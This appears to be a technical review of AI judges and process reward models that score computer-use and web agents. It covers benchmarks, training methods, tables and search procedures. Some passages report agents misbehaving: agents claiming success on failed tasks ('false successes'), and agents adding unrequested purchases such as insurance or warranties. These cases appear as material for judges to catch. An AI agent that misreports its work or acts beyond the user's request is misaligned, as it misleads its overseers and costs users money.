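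The gain is harder to interpret when only a recording is available. On OSReward's hard set, the verifier raised accuracy from 57.4% to 70.4%, but balanced accuracy only from 64.8% to 68.3%. These figures imply that the verifier caught about 74% of the failures and accepted 63% of the successes, while the ordinary judge caught 46% and accepted 84%. Most of the 13-point gain therefore comes from being stricter on a set made up largely of failures. With the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, the verifier reached 73.1% accuracy, beating both Claude Opus 4.8 and a policy of rejecting everything. Its balanced accuracy was 69.2%, still half a point below that of Opus 4.8, which read each record only once.

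A developer may want strictness, for example when choosing successful attempts to train on. It is less useful for deciding which steps of a failed attempt were good.

### Verdicts that change between runs

Sun and colleagues also reran the same judges on the same input, with some randomness in how the models choose their words, and between 6% and 9% of the verdicts changed. Average accuracy hardly moved, because about as many verdicts became correct as became wrong. In training, however, each verdict becomes the reward for one attempt, so an agent may be rewarded for something the same judge would reject on another run.

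In the table above, using different screenshots changed 5% to 7% of verdicts, no more than a rerun would, so the result doesn't show that the screenshots made any difference. Removing the agent's text changed far more verdicts than a rerun would.

A majority vote of the top three judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone, at several times the cost. The top judges tend to fail on the same attempts. If their mistakes were independent, two judges that are each right 89% of the time would both be wrong on about 1% of attempts. Sun and colleagues report an average κ of about 0.71 between judges, which implies that two such judges are both wrong on nearly 4%.

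They also report that at least one judge in the pool gave the correct verdict on 99% of attempts, and suggest that weighting judges by confidence could do better than a plain vote. Weighting might help, but the 99% figure is weak evidence that it would, because a pool of two judges, one that always answers "success" and one that always answers "fail", would include the correct verdict on every attempt.

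More thinking time didn't solve the problem either, adding a few points to the weakest judge's score and almost nothing to the best judges' scores. Paying for a better judge helps up to a point, but judging all 1,019 attempts once costs about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $45 with GPT-5.5, and reinforcement learning needs many more verdicts. Sun and colleagues trained two smaller judges, called OS-Shepherd, mainly to reduce this cost.

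### Finding the decisive screenshot

A judge that sees only the last five screenshots may miss one it needs. For example, if an airline's agent checked the fare rules at step 3 and booked at step 20, the judge won't see the screen with the rules. Showing the judge every screenshot would fix this, but it has its own drawback.

Wan and colleagues tested how extra images affect a judge, using 123 attempts from CUAStepBench in which one screenshot was enough to show whether the agent had succeeded. The judge, CUAJudge running on Qwen3-VL-8B, always received that screenshot. They then added either other screenshots from the same attempt or meaningless noise images of the same size.

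The judge's F1 fell from 68 to 61 as the other screenshots accumulated, even though the decisive image was always included. With noise images instead, F1 stayed level at first and then rose, so length alone can't explain the fall. The real screenshots must have distracted the judge. They also made it more lenient, so it accepted more attempts and was wrong about more of them. Its precision dropped from 56% to 45%, while its recall rose slightly.

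In OSReward, by contrast, judges did about equally well with anywhere from one to sixteen final screenshots. The two results may still be compatible, because an extra screenshot in OSReward may supply missing evidence as well as distract the judge, and these effects could cancel out. Wan and colleagues designed their test to rule out the first effect. They also tested only one small model, and stronger judges may be less easily distracted.

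Their own system, SeekJudge, separates finding the evidence from reading it. It gives one model four roles:

- **Condense** looks at the screenshots before and after each action and writes a few lines about what changed.
- **Ground** works out which button or field the agent's click landed on, since the record may only contain its coordinates.
- **Seek** reads the resulting text timeline. If the timeline doesn't settle the matter, it picks a screenshot and writes a question about it.
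- **Analyze** sees only that question and that screenshot, and answers in text.

Seek can repeat this for up to eight rounds. It then scores the attempt and assigns each step to one of nine classes, three of which count as errors. For the overpriced flight, the timeline might record that a confirmation page appeared. Seek could request the total shown on the page, and Analyze would return "140 dollars". Each role receives at most two images at a time.

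The question-and-answer loop seems to help more with judging steps than with judging whole attempts. In a version built on large models, adding it raised the F1 on error steps from 38.7 to 45.7, and the F1 on whole attempts from 72.6 to 74.9. The text describing what changed on the screen also helped. But these tests give little support for the Ground role. When Wan and colleagues removed it from a version without the loop, the F1 on error steps rose slightly, from 38.7 to 40.1.

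Even so, the small trained version has a step F1 of only 38.0. It can help a developer find suspicious steps, but its labels for individual steps are far from reliable.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem with a verifier that first writes a rubric for the task. The verifier, developed at Microsoft Research with the company Browserbase, then rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion in the rubric and keeps the most relevant ones for each. For example, it would keep a screenshot of the payment page for the criterion "costs at most 100 dollars extra", and perhaps one of a different page for "departs on Saturday morning".

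The verifier writes the rubric before it sees the attempt, because otherwise it tends to write criteria that fit what the agent did. It then scores the attempt twice, once from the record of actions and once with the screenshots. Differences between the two scores can reveal false claims. In one case, an agent buying a face wash wrote the brand "Cardon" as "Caron" and lost a point when the verifier compared the agent's notes with the screen.

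Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on CUAVerifierBench, their own collection of attempts, which has human labels for whole attempts only. In-house experts labelled 140 attempts, and outside annotators labelled another 106. The researchers also used the first 140 to develop the verifier, so the other 106 are the fairer test. The table compares the verifier on those 106 attempts with two older verifiers that used the same model, GPT-5.2.

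| Verifier | Failures wrongly accepted | Successes wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier (Rosset and colleagues) | 8% | 31% |
| WebJudge | 26% | 29% |
| WebVoyager's judge | 28% | 18% |

The new design clearly reduces false acceptances, and it doesn't reject many more successful attempts than WebJudge does. But the rejection rates are very uncertain because the published accuracies imply that only about 17 of the 106 attempts succeeded. Rejecting one more of those would raise the rate in the last column by about six points.

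According to Rosset and colleagues, the verifier agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. On the outside set, its κ with the human labels is 0.58, compared with 0.53 to 0.57 between annotators. Human judgment is not a very demanding standard here, though, since annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts after seeing the verifier's reasoning, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues attribute these changes to failures that the annotators had missed at first. That is likely in many cases, although anchoring could explain some.

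### When fixed checks are wrong

A developer could avoid these problems by having a program check the result, as most agent benchmarks do. But a program recognises only the outcomes that its author thought of. AgentRewardBench, published by Lù and colleagues in April 2025, made it possible to measure how much this matters on the web. As Rosset and colleagues summarise it, the benchmark contains 1,302 attempts by four agent models at tasks from five web benchmarks, with expert labels for success, side effects and repetition. It has no labels for single steps. (Agent-RewardBench, with a hyphen, is a different benchmark from 2025 that includes tests of safety.)

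In the results that Wan and colleagues quote, the fixed rules accepted only 55.9% of the attempts that the experts considered successful, so an agent trained on those rules would get no reward for nearly half of its successes. But 83.8% of the attempts that the rules accepted were successes. Wan and colleagues' trained judge accepted 79.2% of the successes, but only 74.2% of the attempts it accepted were successful. Its F1 is higher, 76.6 against 67.1, yet someone who needs a set of successful attempts with few failures mixed in might still prefer the rules.

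When the benchmark appeared, no model-based judge had a precision above 70%. Several now do. For example, WebJudge with o4-mini reaches 82.0%, but it finds fewer than half of the successes.

Rule-based checks also go wrong outside the web. Wan and colleagues ran Codex as a judge on about 1,000 computer-use attempts with rule-based labels, and it disagreed with the rule on 71. A person who didn't know which verdict came from which source sided with Codex on 48 of those. A judge that disagrees with a benchmark's own check is therefore not always wrong, though this sample can't show how often Codex and the rule were both wrong. Sun and colleagues found that even the best judges disagree with such checks on roughly a quarter of desktop attempts, so errors in the checks matter when comparing results across benchmarks.

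The experts' labels also depend on how success is defined. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 attempts that AgentRewardBench lists as successes and considered 8 of them failures under their own guidelines. Those guidelines define success by whether a reasonable user would regard the task as done, and they are strict about unrequested side effects.

### Side effects and safety breaches

An agent can cause harm while doing what the user asked. If an airline's agent books the right flight at the right price but also adds travel insurance that the user didn't request, a judge that checks only the flight will pass it. A judge that labels steps by working backwards from the result would also have no basis for marking down the step that added the insurance.

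In OSReward, annotators graded each successful attempt for alignment, meaning how well the agent's actions stayed within what the user wanted. Of the 439 attempts, 380 got the top grade. The other 59 contained a minor action outside the task, such as adding an unwanted item to a shopping cart and then removing it.

The judges were poor at telling these apart. Averaged over the two grades, accuracy was 58.7% for GPT-5.5 and 52.9% for Claude Opus 4.8. A judge that always gave the top grade would score 50%, and most judges gave it almost every time. They did better at grading efficiency, perhaps because wasted steps are easier to see in the record than actions that don't serve the request.

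This test deliberately covers only mild cases, where the effects were negligible or the agent had reversed them. Sun and colleagues treat lasting harm as a safety matter and removed the one successful attempt that involved it. A judge might be better at noticing a deleted mailbox than a briefly archived email, but we can't tell from these scores.

Rosset and colleagues give their verifier a separate pass that looks for unrequested actions with real consequences, such as buying a warranty along with a product, because a rubric written from the task can't list everything that might go wrong. An unrequested purchase almost always makes the attempt a failure, but it only partly lowers the separate score for how well the agent worked, by an amount that depends on how serious the purchase is. The results in the table above are for the whole verifier, so they don't show how many unrequested actions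 this pass finds.

That separate score also treats the consequences of a mistake differently from AgentProcessBench. Rosset and colleagues try to make the criteria independent, so that the agent doesn't lose points on everything that follows one early mistake. They also don't penalise it for obstacles outside its control, such as a sold-out flight or a login page for which it has no password. Each attempt gets a single number, which can show that the agent worked well in difficult circumstances but not which of its steps were sound.

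Researchers also test judges on safety and error recovery by showing them two whole attempts and asking which is better. One agent might refuse a harmful request while the other carries it out, or try a new approach after a tool call fails while the other keeps repeating the call. In some pairs, the worse attempt was made by slightly changing a good one, so a judge can't rely on a general impression. Such pairs have been difficult for judges, and their accuracy falls sharply when the attempts are long. As with pairs of single steps, a judge that reliably prefers the refusal might still accept the harmful attempt when shown it alone. It might also fail to find the step at which the agent should have stopped.

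## How step-level judges are trained

Sun and colleagues estimate that labelling OSReward by hand took about 800 hours, or about 47 minutes for each of its 1,019 attempts, and the labels don't cover individual steps. A developer who wants tens of thousands of training examples can't have people label them at that rate. Most methods therefore take their labels from the results of further attempts, from experts' demonstrations or from other models, and a judge tends to inherit the faults of the source of its labels.

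### Letting the agent carry on

Math-Shepherd labels a step by the share of continuations from it that succeed, and this method also works for agents. In the first flight example, the agent books the 140-dollar flight despite the customer's 100-dollar limit. If the agent is run eight times from that point, and in three of those runs it notices that the flight is over the limit and switches her to the 60-dollar one, the booking gets a value of 3/8, or 0.375.

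Choudhury trained a PRM on values of this kind and called the method AgentPRM. For an action $a$ in state $s$ (the history up to that point), the training target is the average result of all the attempts in which the agent took that action in that state:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}(s,a)|}\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{G}(s,a)}\ \sum_{k=t}^{T-1}\gamma^{k-t} r_k.$$

Here $\mathcal{G}(s,a)$ is the set of those attempts, and $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, which is usually zero until the end. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less if it is below 1. With $\gamma = 1$ and a final reward of 1 for success, $\hat{Q}$ is simply the share of attempts that succeeded. The PRM's own prediction $Q_\phi$ then learns from the loss

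$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{Q}\log Q_\phi(s,a) + (1-\hat{Q})\log\left(1-Q_\phi(s,a)\right)\right],$$

which, for a target of 0.375, is smallest when the PRM also predicts 0.375.

Eight continuations give only a rough estimate of a step's true success rate. If three of the eight succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 76%. They also take a lot of compute. Labelling every step of a fifteen-step attempt this way takes 112 continuations (the last step needs none) and 840 further agent steps, if every continuation ends at step fifteen.

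To avoid this, Choudhury ran the agent many times on the same tasks and averaged the results of attempts that passed through the same state. This suits ALFWorld, the household text game he used, because its commands are short and attempts overlap. Even there, relatively few states came up more than once. When a state appears in only one attempt, the average is just that attempt's result, so the good steps of a failed attempt get the same low label as the bad ones. The PRM can then correct for this only by generalising from similar states in other attempts.

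As with Math-Shepherd's labels, a step's value depends on which model continues from it, so Choudhury collects new rollouts and retrains the PRM after each round of agent training. During a round, a penalty keeps the agent close to the version that produced the PRM's data, because the PRM's scores become less accurate as the agent's behaviour changes.

Noisy values can hurt an agent's performance. With a PRM trained on 10,000 rollouts, one agent's success rate fell from 64% to 32% before recovering. Choudhury made training steadier by mixing the noisy target with a second estimate of how much each action improved an older reference agent's chance of success. This estimate was learned from 70,000 of that agent's rollouts. The method requires an existing reference agent and the rollouts to evaluate it.

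All of this assumes a reliable way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. For tasks without one, Choudhury proposes InversePRM, which learns from demonstrations by an expert. It trains the PRM to tell the expert's steps from the agent's by looking at

$$Q_\phi(s,a) - \gamma\, Q_\phi(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action that the current agent would take there. The loss pushes this difference up for the expert and down for the agent. Agents learned faster from these scores than from AgentPRM's, but the method needed 10,000 demonstrations from a stronger agent. It also treats every step by the agent being trained as a negative example, including steps as good as the expert's, so the judge may learn to mark down valid alternatives.

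### Promise and progress

*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same name for a different method. Its PRM learns a step's promise, which is the agent's chance of success after that step, and its progress, which is the change in that chance since the previous step. The method doesn't score actions as right or wrong, since a web agent that clicks the wrong button can usually go back. If the airline's agent had a 0.875 chance of success before the wrong booking and 0.375 after it, the booking's promise is 0.375 and its progress is −0.5.

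In reinforcement learning, progress corresponds to the advantage, the value of an action minus the value of the state in which the agent took it. When rewards arrive only at the end and the environment always responds to an action in the same way, this equals the change in value from one step to the next. Let $M_t$ be the PRM's prediction for step $t$, $\hat{Q}_t$ the target, and $e_t = M_t - \hat{Q}_t$ the error. The loss of Xi and colleagues then simplifies to

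$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}e_t^2 + \beta\,(e_t - e_{t-1})^2\right],$$

with $\beta = 1$ in their experiments.

The second term penalises errors that differ between neighbouring steps. Suppose one PRM predicts 0.975 and 0.475 for the two values above, and another predicts 0.775 and 0.475. Every prediction is off by 0.1, so the first term is the same for both models. But the first model predicts the correct drop of 0.5, while the second predicts a drop of 0.3, which adds 0.04 to its loss.

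Xi and colleagues motivate the progress term with the example of an agent that must leave a page to log in before it can post a comment there. An accurate promise score would already rate the login step highly, because the agent can't succeed without it. But agents guided by a PRM trained without the progress term did worse, so the term does seem to help, probably because learned promise scores are inaccurate.

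The method also needs fewer rollouts, because it uses the PRM's own predictions for later steps in place of fresh continuations. This is called temporal-difference learning. If $\gamma = 1$ and the attempt ends at step $T$ with result $R$, the target works out as a weighted average:

$$\hat{Q}_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{j=0}^{T-t-1}\lambda^{j} M_{t+j} + \lambda^{T-t}R.$$

With their setting of $\lambda = 0.95$, the real result makes up about 60% of the target ten steps before the end, and the PRM's predictions for the steps in between make up the rest. If the agent notices the overcharge two steps after the booking and the PRM's prediction rises, the targets for the earlier steps rise too. This doesn't require anyone to rerun the agent from those steps.

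Xi and colleagues sampled 16 complete attempts at each task. The rollout-based method they compared against sampled one attempt and continued it 16 times from every step. It used 1.9 times as many tokens on the shopping tasks of WebShop and 2.8 times as many in BabyAI, a grid world. The difference should be larger on long tasks, which have more steps to continue from and longer continuations.

The temporal-difference labels also led to slightly better choices between attempts. When the PRM trained on them picked the best of 64 attempts, the agent succeeded on 74% of WebShop tasks, compared with 72% when the PRM was trained on rollout labels. However, the rollout labels were the crude kind that Math-Shepherd used for training, so a step that led to success once in sixteen tries got the same label as one that led to it every time. The comparison therefore shows that temporal-difference labels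 take less compute to produce, but they might not lead to better choices than labels that average the rollouts.

Because the PRM learns from its own predictions, its early mistakes also become part of its later targets. The formula for progress is unreliable when the environment is unpredictable. For example, if a customer refuses to give her booking number, which can't happen in WebShop or BabyAI, the chance of success drops through no fault of the agent, but the formula lowers the score of the agent's next step.

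### Checklists and written judgments

A value of 0.375 tells a developer nothing about what went wrong, and getting it requires an environment where the agent can safely try again. Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Shepherd*, trained a judge for web agents that needs no continuations and explains its scores. It first writes a checklist of subgoals for the task. For each proposed action it then writes feedback and answers "Yes", "In Progress" or "No" for every item. With $L$ items, the score is

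$$r = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[P_l(\text{Yes}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P_l(\text{In Progress})\right],$$

where $P_l$ is the probability that the model gives to each answer for item $l$. A checklist for the flight change might be "find the booking", "find a Saturday-morning flight within the limit" and "change the booking". After step 3, the judge might give "Yes" a probability of 0.95 for the first item and 0.90 for the second, and "In Progress" 0.20 for the third, with the remaining probability on "No". The score would be (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.10)/3 = 0.65.

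A checklist score measures how much of the task is complete. In a sample of 30 successful and 30 failed attempts, the score climbed steadily in the successes and stayed fairly flat in the failures. A pointless step near the end can therefore score higher than an essential one near the beginning. This doesn't matter when the judge compares several actions for the same step, but it means the scores can't be used directly to label steps as good or bad. Like other rubrics written from the task, a checklist also misses unrequested side effects.

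The training data contain about 40,000 pairs of actions. Human annotators wrote tasks for real websites and demonstrated them, taking a median of about 5 steps for easy tasks and 20 for hard ones. GPT-4o wrote a checklist from each demonstration. To get wrong actions, Kim and colleagues had several models propose alternatives at each step, used rules to filter out some that were equally valid, and kept the remaining ones that differed from the annotator's action. They then trained models with 3 and 8 billion parameters to write the feedback and judgments by predicting the next word.

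They also built a test set, WebRewardBench, with 707 instances from Mind2Web and 69 from WebArena. Each contains the expert's action and four rejected ones. The table gives two measures, both as percentages, for judges that read the page as text. Mean reciprocal rank averages 1 divided by the rank the judge gives the expert's action, so a judge that always ranks it second scores 50%. Trajectory accuracy is the share of tasks in which the judge ranks the expert's action first at every step.

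| Judge | Mean reciprocal rank, Mind2Web (new domains) | Trajectory accuracy, Mind2Web (new domains) | Mean reciprocal rank, WebArena | Trajectory accuracy, WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no checklist | 45.4 | 0.8 | 34.4 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with checklist | 63.3 | 12.4 | 60.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4o, no checklist | 59.8 | 3.3 | 59.2 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4o, with checklist | 70.2 | 11.6 | 69.7 | 15.0 |
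| Web-Shepherd, 3 billion | 87.2 | 47.1 | 91.1 | 60.0 |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion | 91.3 | 61.2 | 97.8 | 85.0 |

A random order of five actions gives a mean reciprocal rank of 45.7%, so GPT-4o-mini without a checklist does no better than chance. The checklist alone improves the score a lot, and training brings a larger improvement. The paper's introduction compares Web-Shepherd's 85% on WebArena to GPT-4o-mini's 5%, but GPT-4o-mini gets 15% when given the same text and checklist. All the WebArena trajectory scores are multiples of 5%, which suggests about twenty tasks, so 85% would be 17 of them.

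The two general models date from 2024, and Web-Shepherd has an advantage because the test resembles its training data. In each training pair, the right action came from a person and the wrong one from a model. A judge could therefore learn to recognise what a person would do without learning whether the action helps, and this shortcut would probably also work on WebRewardBench. It might be useful for guiding a web agent, but it would fail on good actions that people rarely take. On ToolPRMBench, where the actions are tool calls, Web-Shepherd did no better than guessing.

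Kim and colleagues also trained a version on the same data with the Bradley-Terry loss, which is common for reward models that learn from preferences:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\log\sigma\left(r(a^+) - r(a^-)\right).$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores of the better and worse actions into a probability. The loss shrinks as that difference grows, and the model doesn't have to write an explanation. This version did worse, especially on WebArena, whose sites weren't in the training data, and it made little use of the checklist. Choudhury found no such gap between Bradley-Terry and his own loss, but neither of his versions wrote explanations. His Bradley-Terry version also had less data, because it could only use states from which the agent had tried more than one action.

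A judge that writes out its judgments can still be wrong. Web-Shepherd often undervalued actions whose benefit appears only later, such as scrolling down to the information the agent needs. It also failed to account for what earlier actions had done, and it invented checklist items, such as using a filter that the website didn't have. Invented items are particularly damaging because the judge applies them to every step of the attempt.

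### Training on pairs of actions

Li and colleagues' judge, ToolPRM, picks the better of two actions. They trained three versions of Qwen3-4B on 542 pairs of actions from BFCL and ToolSandbox, and randomized the order within each pair so that the judge couldn't learn to favour a position.

ToolPRM-Base is trained to output only the label $y_t$, which is 1 or 2. Its loss is $-\log p(y_t \mid \text{input})$, which increases as the model assigns less probability to the correct label. ToolPRM-CoT is trained to write short reasoning $r_t$ before the label, using reasoning from GPT-5-mini as the training target. Its loss is $-\log p(r_t, y_t \mid \text{input})$.

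ToolPRM-GRPO adds reinforcement learning after this kind of supervised training. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) samples several answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The judge writes out its reasoning eight times for each pair, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it ends with the right choice and 0 otherwise. The judge can therefore develop any reasoning that leads to correct choices, instead of copying another model's. It learns nothing from a pair when all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, because none scores above the average.

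| Judge | BFCL | ToolSandbox | GTA | ToolTalk | Average on GTA and ToolTalk | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 30.1 | 37.8 | 63.5 | 66.2 | 64.9 | |
| ToolPRM-Base | 47.7 | 77.7 | 38.1 | 65.1 | 51.6 | −20.4% |
| ToolPRM-CoT | 57.7 | 83.0 | 55.1 | 56.9 | 56.0 | −13.6% |
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 86.4 | 70.0 | 84.7 | 73.3 | 79.0 | +21.8% |

All three versions improved greatly on the two sources that supplied their training pairs. On GTA and ToolTalk, which supplied none, supervised training alone made the judge worse than its starting model, by about 13 points for ToolPRM-Base and 9 for ToolPRM-CoT. Reinforcement learning improved the judge by 14 points. Li and colleagues conclude that the supervised versions learned patterns specific to their training sources, while reinforcement learning encouraged a more general ability.

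The GTA scores support the first half of that. ToolPRM-Base picks the correct action in only 38.1% of the pairs there, which is below chance, so it must have learned a cue that favors the wrong action in GTA. The cue may be the style of the annotating model, which wrote the correct actions in BFCL and ToolSandbox but not in GTA. ToolPRM-GRPO scores 84.7% on GTA, so this cue alone is unlikely to explain its 86.4% on BFCL.

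The case for reinforcement learning itself is less certain. ToolPRM-GRPO received more training than the other two, and it could reason before answering, while ToolPRM-Base had to answer immediately. A fairer test would give a supervised version the same amount of training and let it reason first. The result also comes from only one small model and 204 unseen pairs.

ToolPRM-GRPO averages 78.6% over all four sources, above GPT-5's 74.4%, but it trained on two of them, though no instruction had pairs in both the training and test sets. On the other two, GTA and ToolTalk, GPT-5 averages 84.9% and Claude Haiku 4.5 averages 92.3%. ToolPRM-GRPO is still impressive for its size, and it is much cheaper to run.

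Researchers can also make pairs artificially by inserting mistakes into correct trajectories, but this helps only if real agents make similar mistakes. Li and colleagues had a model insert a chosen type of mistake, such as a wrong parameter. Training on such pairs raised GTA scores by more than 22% in relative terms, but on ToolTalk one version improved only slightly and the other got a little worse.

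### Learning from a stronger judge

In distillation, a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Wan and colleagues trained SeekJudge-9B this way, starting from about 20 attempts that a person had labelled in detail. These "seeds" were far too few to train a model on, so the researchers used them to improve a prompt.

The person scored each seed attempt from 0 to 100 on seven qualities, including completion, wasted steps and the reliability of the evidence for success, and assigned every step to one of nine classes. An automatic search then looked for a prompt that made DeepSeek-V3.2 judge the seed attempts as the person had. A second search tuned the instructions for choosing which screenshots to examine, using Codex's descriptions of about 1,000 attempts.

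With these prompts, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash judged attempts at 10,905 tasks, with Gemini reading the screenshots. Wan and colleagues recorded the inputs and outputs of each of the system's four roles and trained a single 9-billion-parameter model on the records. This model therefore learned how to search for evidence as well as what verdict to give.

SeekJudge-9B has an F1 of 38.0 on CUAStepBench's error steps, compared with 27.3 for the same system running on an untrained 8-billion-parameter model. Training probably accounts for much of the difference, but the two models also come from different generations of Qwen. The larger version of SeekJudge does better than SeekJudge-9B, but it uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro rather than DeepSeek-V3.2, the model that taught SeekJudge-9B, so the gap doesn't measure how much worse the student is than its teacher. The test cases may also be unusually hard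 for a student that imitates the teacher models, because Wan and colleagues selected attempts on which those models were unsure.

The main risk is that the twenty seeds used in a prompt search can't cover every way a step can go wrong. If the teacher misreads a certain kind of screen and no seed contains one, the student will train on the same error many times and learn it as correct.

### Training against false successes

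To guard more carefully against the teacher's errors, Sun and colleagues built their training set, OS-Shepherd-100K, from verdicts on which several strong judges agreed. They had found most judges lenient, including toward "false successes" (failed attempts that the agent reports as complete), and a judge trained on one model's verdicts would probably learn that leniency.

The researchers collected 321,631 verdicts on attempts by five families of agents, varying how many screenshots the judges saw. They kept an attempt only if the verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges dissented, which removed about 15% of the attempts. Each of the resulting 96,600 examples also includes a judge's written reasoning. The researchers collected many real failures because a judge trained on few failures can't learn to reject them.

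Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models in two stages. The models first learned to reproduce the agreed verdicts and the reasoning. This corrected most of their leniency, but they still accepted some false claims of success. When the researchers asked a model about the same attempt several times, it often caught the false claim in some of its answers. They collected these cases for a second stage with GRPO, which rewards answers that get the verdict right, to correct the fault that the benchmark had exposed.

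The table compares the models before training and after both stages. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Test set | Failures caught | Successes accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | Full | 59.9 → 86.0 | 98.9 → 86.6 | 79.4 → 86.3 |
| 9 billion parameters | Hard | 14.1 → 57.6 | 97.7 → 66.3 | 55.9 → 61.9 |
| 35 billion parameters | Full | 74.5 → 86.2 | 92.4 → 85.0 | 83.5 → 85.6 |
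| 35 billion parameters | Hard | 36.9 → 60.1 | 83.7 → 68.6 | 60.3 → 64.3 |

After both training stages, the smaller model catches four times as many failures on the hard set as it did before, but it also rejects a third of the real successes, up from almost none. Balanced accuracy rises by six points, so the judge did get better at telling success from failure, but most of the change comes from a stricter standard. These results don't isolate the effect of the second stage, reinforcement learning. Since the first stage had already removed most of the leniency, reinforcement learning may account for only a modest share of the gains.

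The stricter standard carried over to OSWorld, AndroidWorld and WebArena, three benchmarks that supplied no training data. Sun and colleagues again describe the effect as a shift towards catching failures, with balanced accuracy roughly flat. When Wan and colleagues tested judges on whole attempts in CUAStepBench, the smaller OS-Shepherd had an F1 of 68.4, compared with 74.2 for SeekJudge-9B and 66.7 for CUAJudge running on an untrained 8-billion-parameter model.

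If every strong judge accepts a false claim of success, the example passes the agreement filter and enters the training set as a success. OS-Shepherd can therefore learn to catch only the false claims that its teachers catch, which may be one reason it performs worse than the best of them. The filter also discards cases where the judges disagree, including some of the most instructive ones.

OS-Shepherd's main advantage is cost. A modest reinforcement-learning run of 200 updates, each with 16 tasks and 16 attempts per task, needs 51,200 verdicts. Sun and colleagues estimate that these would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $68 with the smaller OS-Shepherd.

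OS-Shepherd judges whole attempts, so it can't show an agent which step was wrong. The same approach could be applied to steps, since judges on AgentProcessBench also give +1 too often. It would need labels that judges agree on for single steps, and they probably agree on those less often than on whole attempts.

### Training on a benchmark's own labels

Developers can train judges on the human step labels in existing benchmarks. In one experiment, training on 800 labelled attempts from AgentProcessBench raised a judge's step accuracy on validation attempts from 55.3% to 74.6%.

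Some of the gain from 55.3% to 74.6% may be easy to get. About 63% of the steps in AgentProcessBench are labelled +1, so the judge could gain nearly eight points by learning to always answer +1. It could gain more by learning Fan and colleagues' labelling conventions, such as the error-propagation rule. That would help a developer who wants labels of this kind, but it isn't the same as getting better at finding mistakes. Still, 74.6% is almost twelve points above the score for always answering +1, and the conventions probably don't explain all of that difference.

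Training on 800 of the 1,000 attempts leaves 200 for testing, with about 1,700 steps. These are enough to measure overall accuracy to within a few points, but only about 85 would be neutral, too few to measure precisely whether the judge recognises useful exploration. The test is also less independent because the remaining attempts come from the same five agents and four sources as the training data. Each task has five attempts, so if the split put some in training and others in validation, the judge may have learned the solutions to the validation tasks.

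ToolPRM's two supervised versions improved on new pairs from their training sources but got worse on pairs from other sources. Testing on the training sources alone would have shown only the improvement. Training on AgentProcessBench is therefore worthwhile for a developer who can test the judge on human labels from other agents and tasks. However, few collections of human step labels exist, and each one developers train on leaves one fewer for testing.

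## Using step scores to choose between actions and attempts

A judge can improve an agent's results without further training the agent, by choosing between whole attempts or single actions. Some methods also let the agent go back and try another branch. These methods differ mainly in how many actions the agent carries out and then discards, which matters a great deal when actions have real consequences, such as charging someone's card.

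### Three procedures

In best-of-N over whole attempts, the agent runs N times from the same starting point, and the system keeps the attempt with the highest score:

$$\hat{\tau} = \arg\max_{i \le N} R(\tau_i).$$

The score $R$ can be a single verdict on the attempt or a summary of its step scores, such as the share of steps labelled +1. Eight runs of the flight change could make eight bookings, so each run needs its own copy of the booking system, or someone has to reset the system between runs. The agent then has to repeat the highest-scoring attempt on the real system, and the 60-dollar seat may be gone by then. If the agent only reads, for example to answer a question from web pages, the attempts don't interfere with one another.

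In best-of-N over single actions, the policy proposes M actions at each step, and the agent carries out only the one the judge prefers:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a \in \{a^{(1)},\ldots,a^{(M)}\}} Q_\phi(h_t, a).$$

Before step 4, the agent might propose booking the 7:40 flight, booking the 10:15, or asking the customer which she wants. The judge picks one and the agent takes only that action, so this method works in the real world. But the judge has to choose before any result is available, and the agent can't undo a bad choice.

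Beam search keeps several attempts going at once. Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, set it out as follows:

1. Sample $W_1 \times W_2$ first actions.
2. Score the resulting states and keep the best $W_1$.
3. Sample $W_2$ next actions from each of these.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every surviving attempt has ended.

With both widths set to 5, the judge scores 25 candidates at each step and the system keeps five. If two of the five continue the same attempt in different ways, the system has to copy the environment at the point where they split. For example, the customer may be booked on the 7:40 flight in one copy and the 10:15 in the other.

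Tree search can also return to an earlier state. According to *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search* (2025), adapting a tree search to language models only requires defining how the system generates new states and how it evaluates them. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, did this for web agents. Their judge estimates the chance of success from the instruction $I$ and the screens so far:

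$$v_p = f_v(I, \{o_1, \ldots, o_p\}) \in [0, 1].$$

The system keeps a queue of states it has reached but not yet scored, ranked by their parents' scores because scoring each new state immediately would require more backtracking. It takes the top state from the queue, has the judge score it, and records it if it is the best so far. If the score passes a threshold, or the judge has scored $c$ states, the search stops and the agent goes to the best state found. Otherwise the policy proposes $b$ actions, and the system executes all of them and adds the resulting states to the queue. With Koh and colleagues' settings ($b = 5$, $c = 20$), one search can execute up to 95 actions to find a path of five or fewer.

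VisualWebArena is a benchmark of tasks on simulated shopping, forum and classified-ad sites. With at most five actions per task, search raised GPT-4o's success rate on it from 18.9% to 26.4% and Llama-3-70B's from 7.6% to 16.7%. GPT-4o without search reached only 19.8% when it could take 30 actions, so search helped more than longer attempts in this test. Both models are from 2024, and stronger agents may gain less because they make fewer mistakes to undo.

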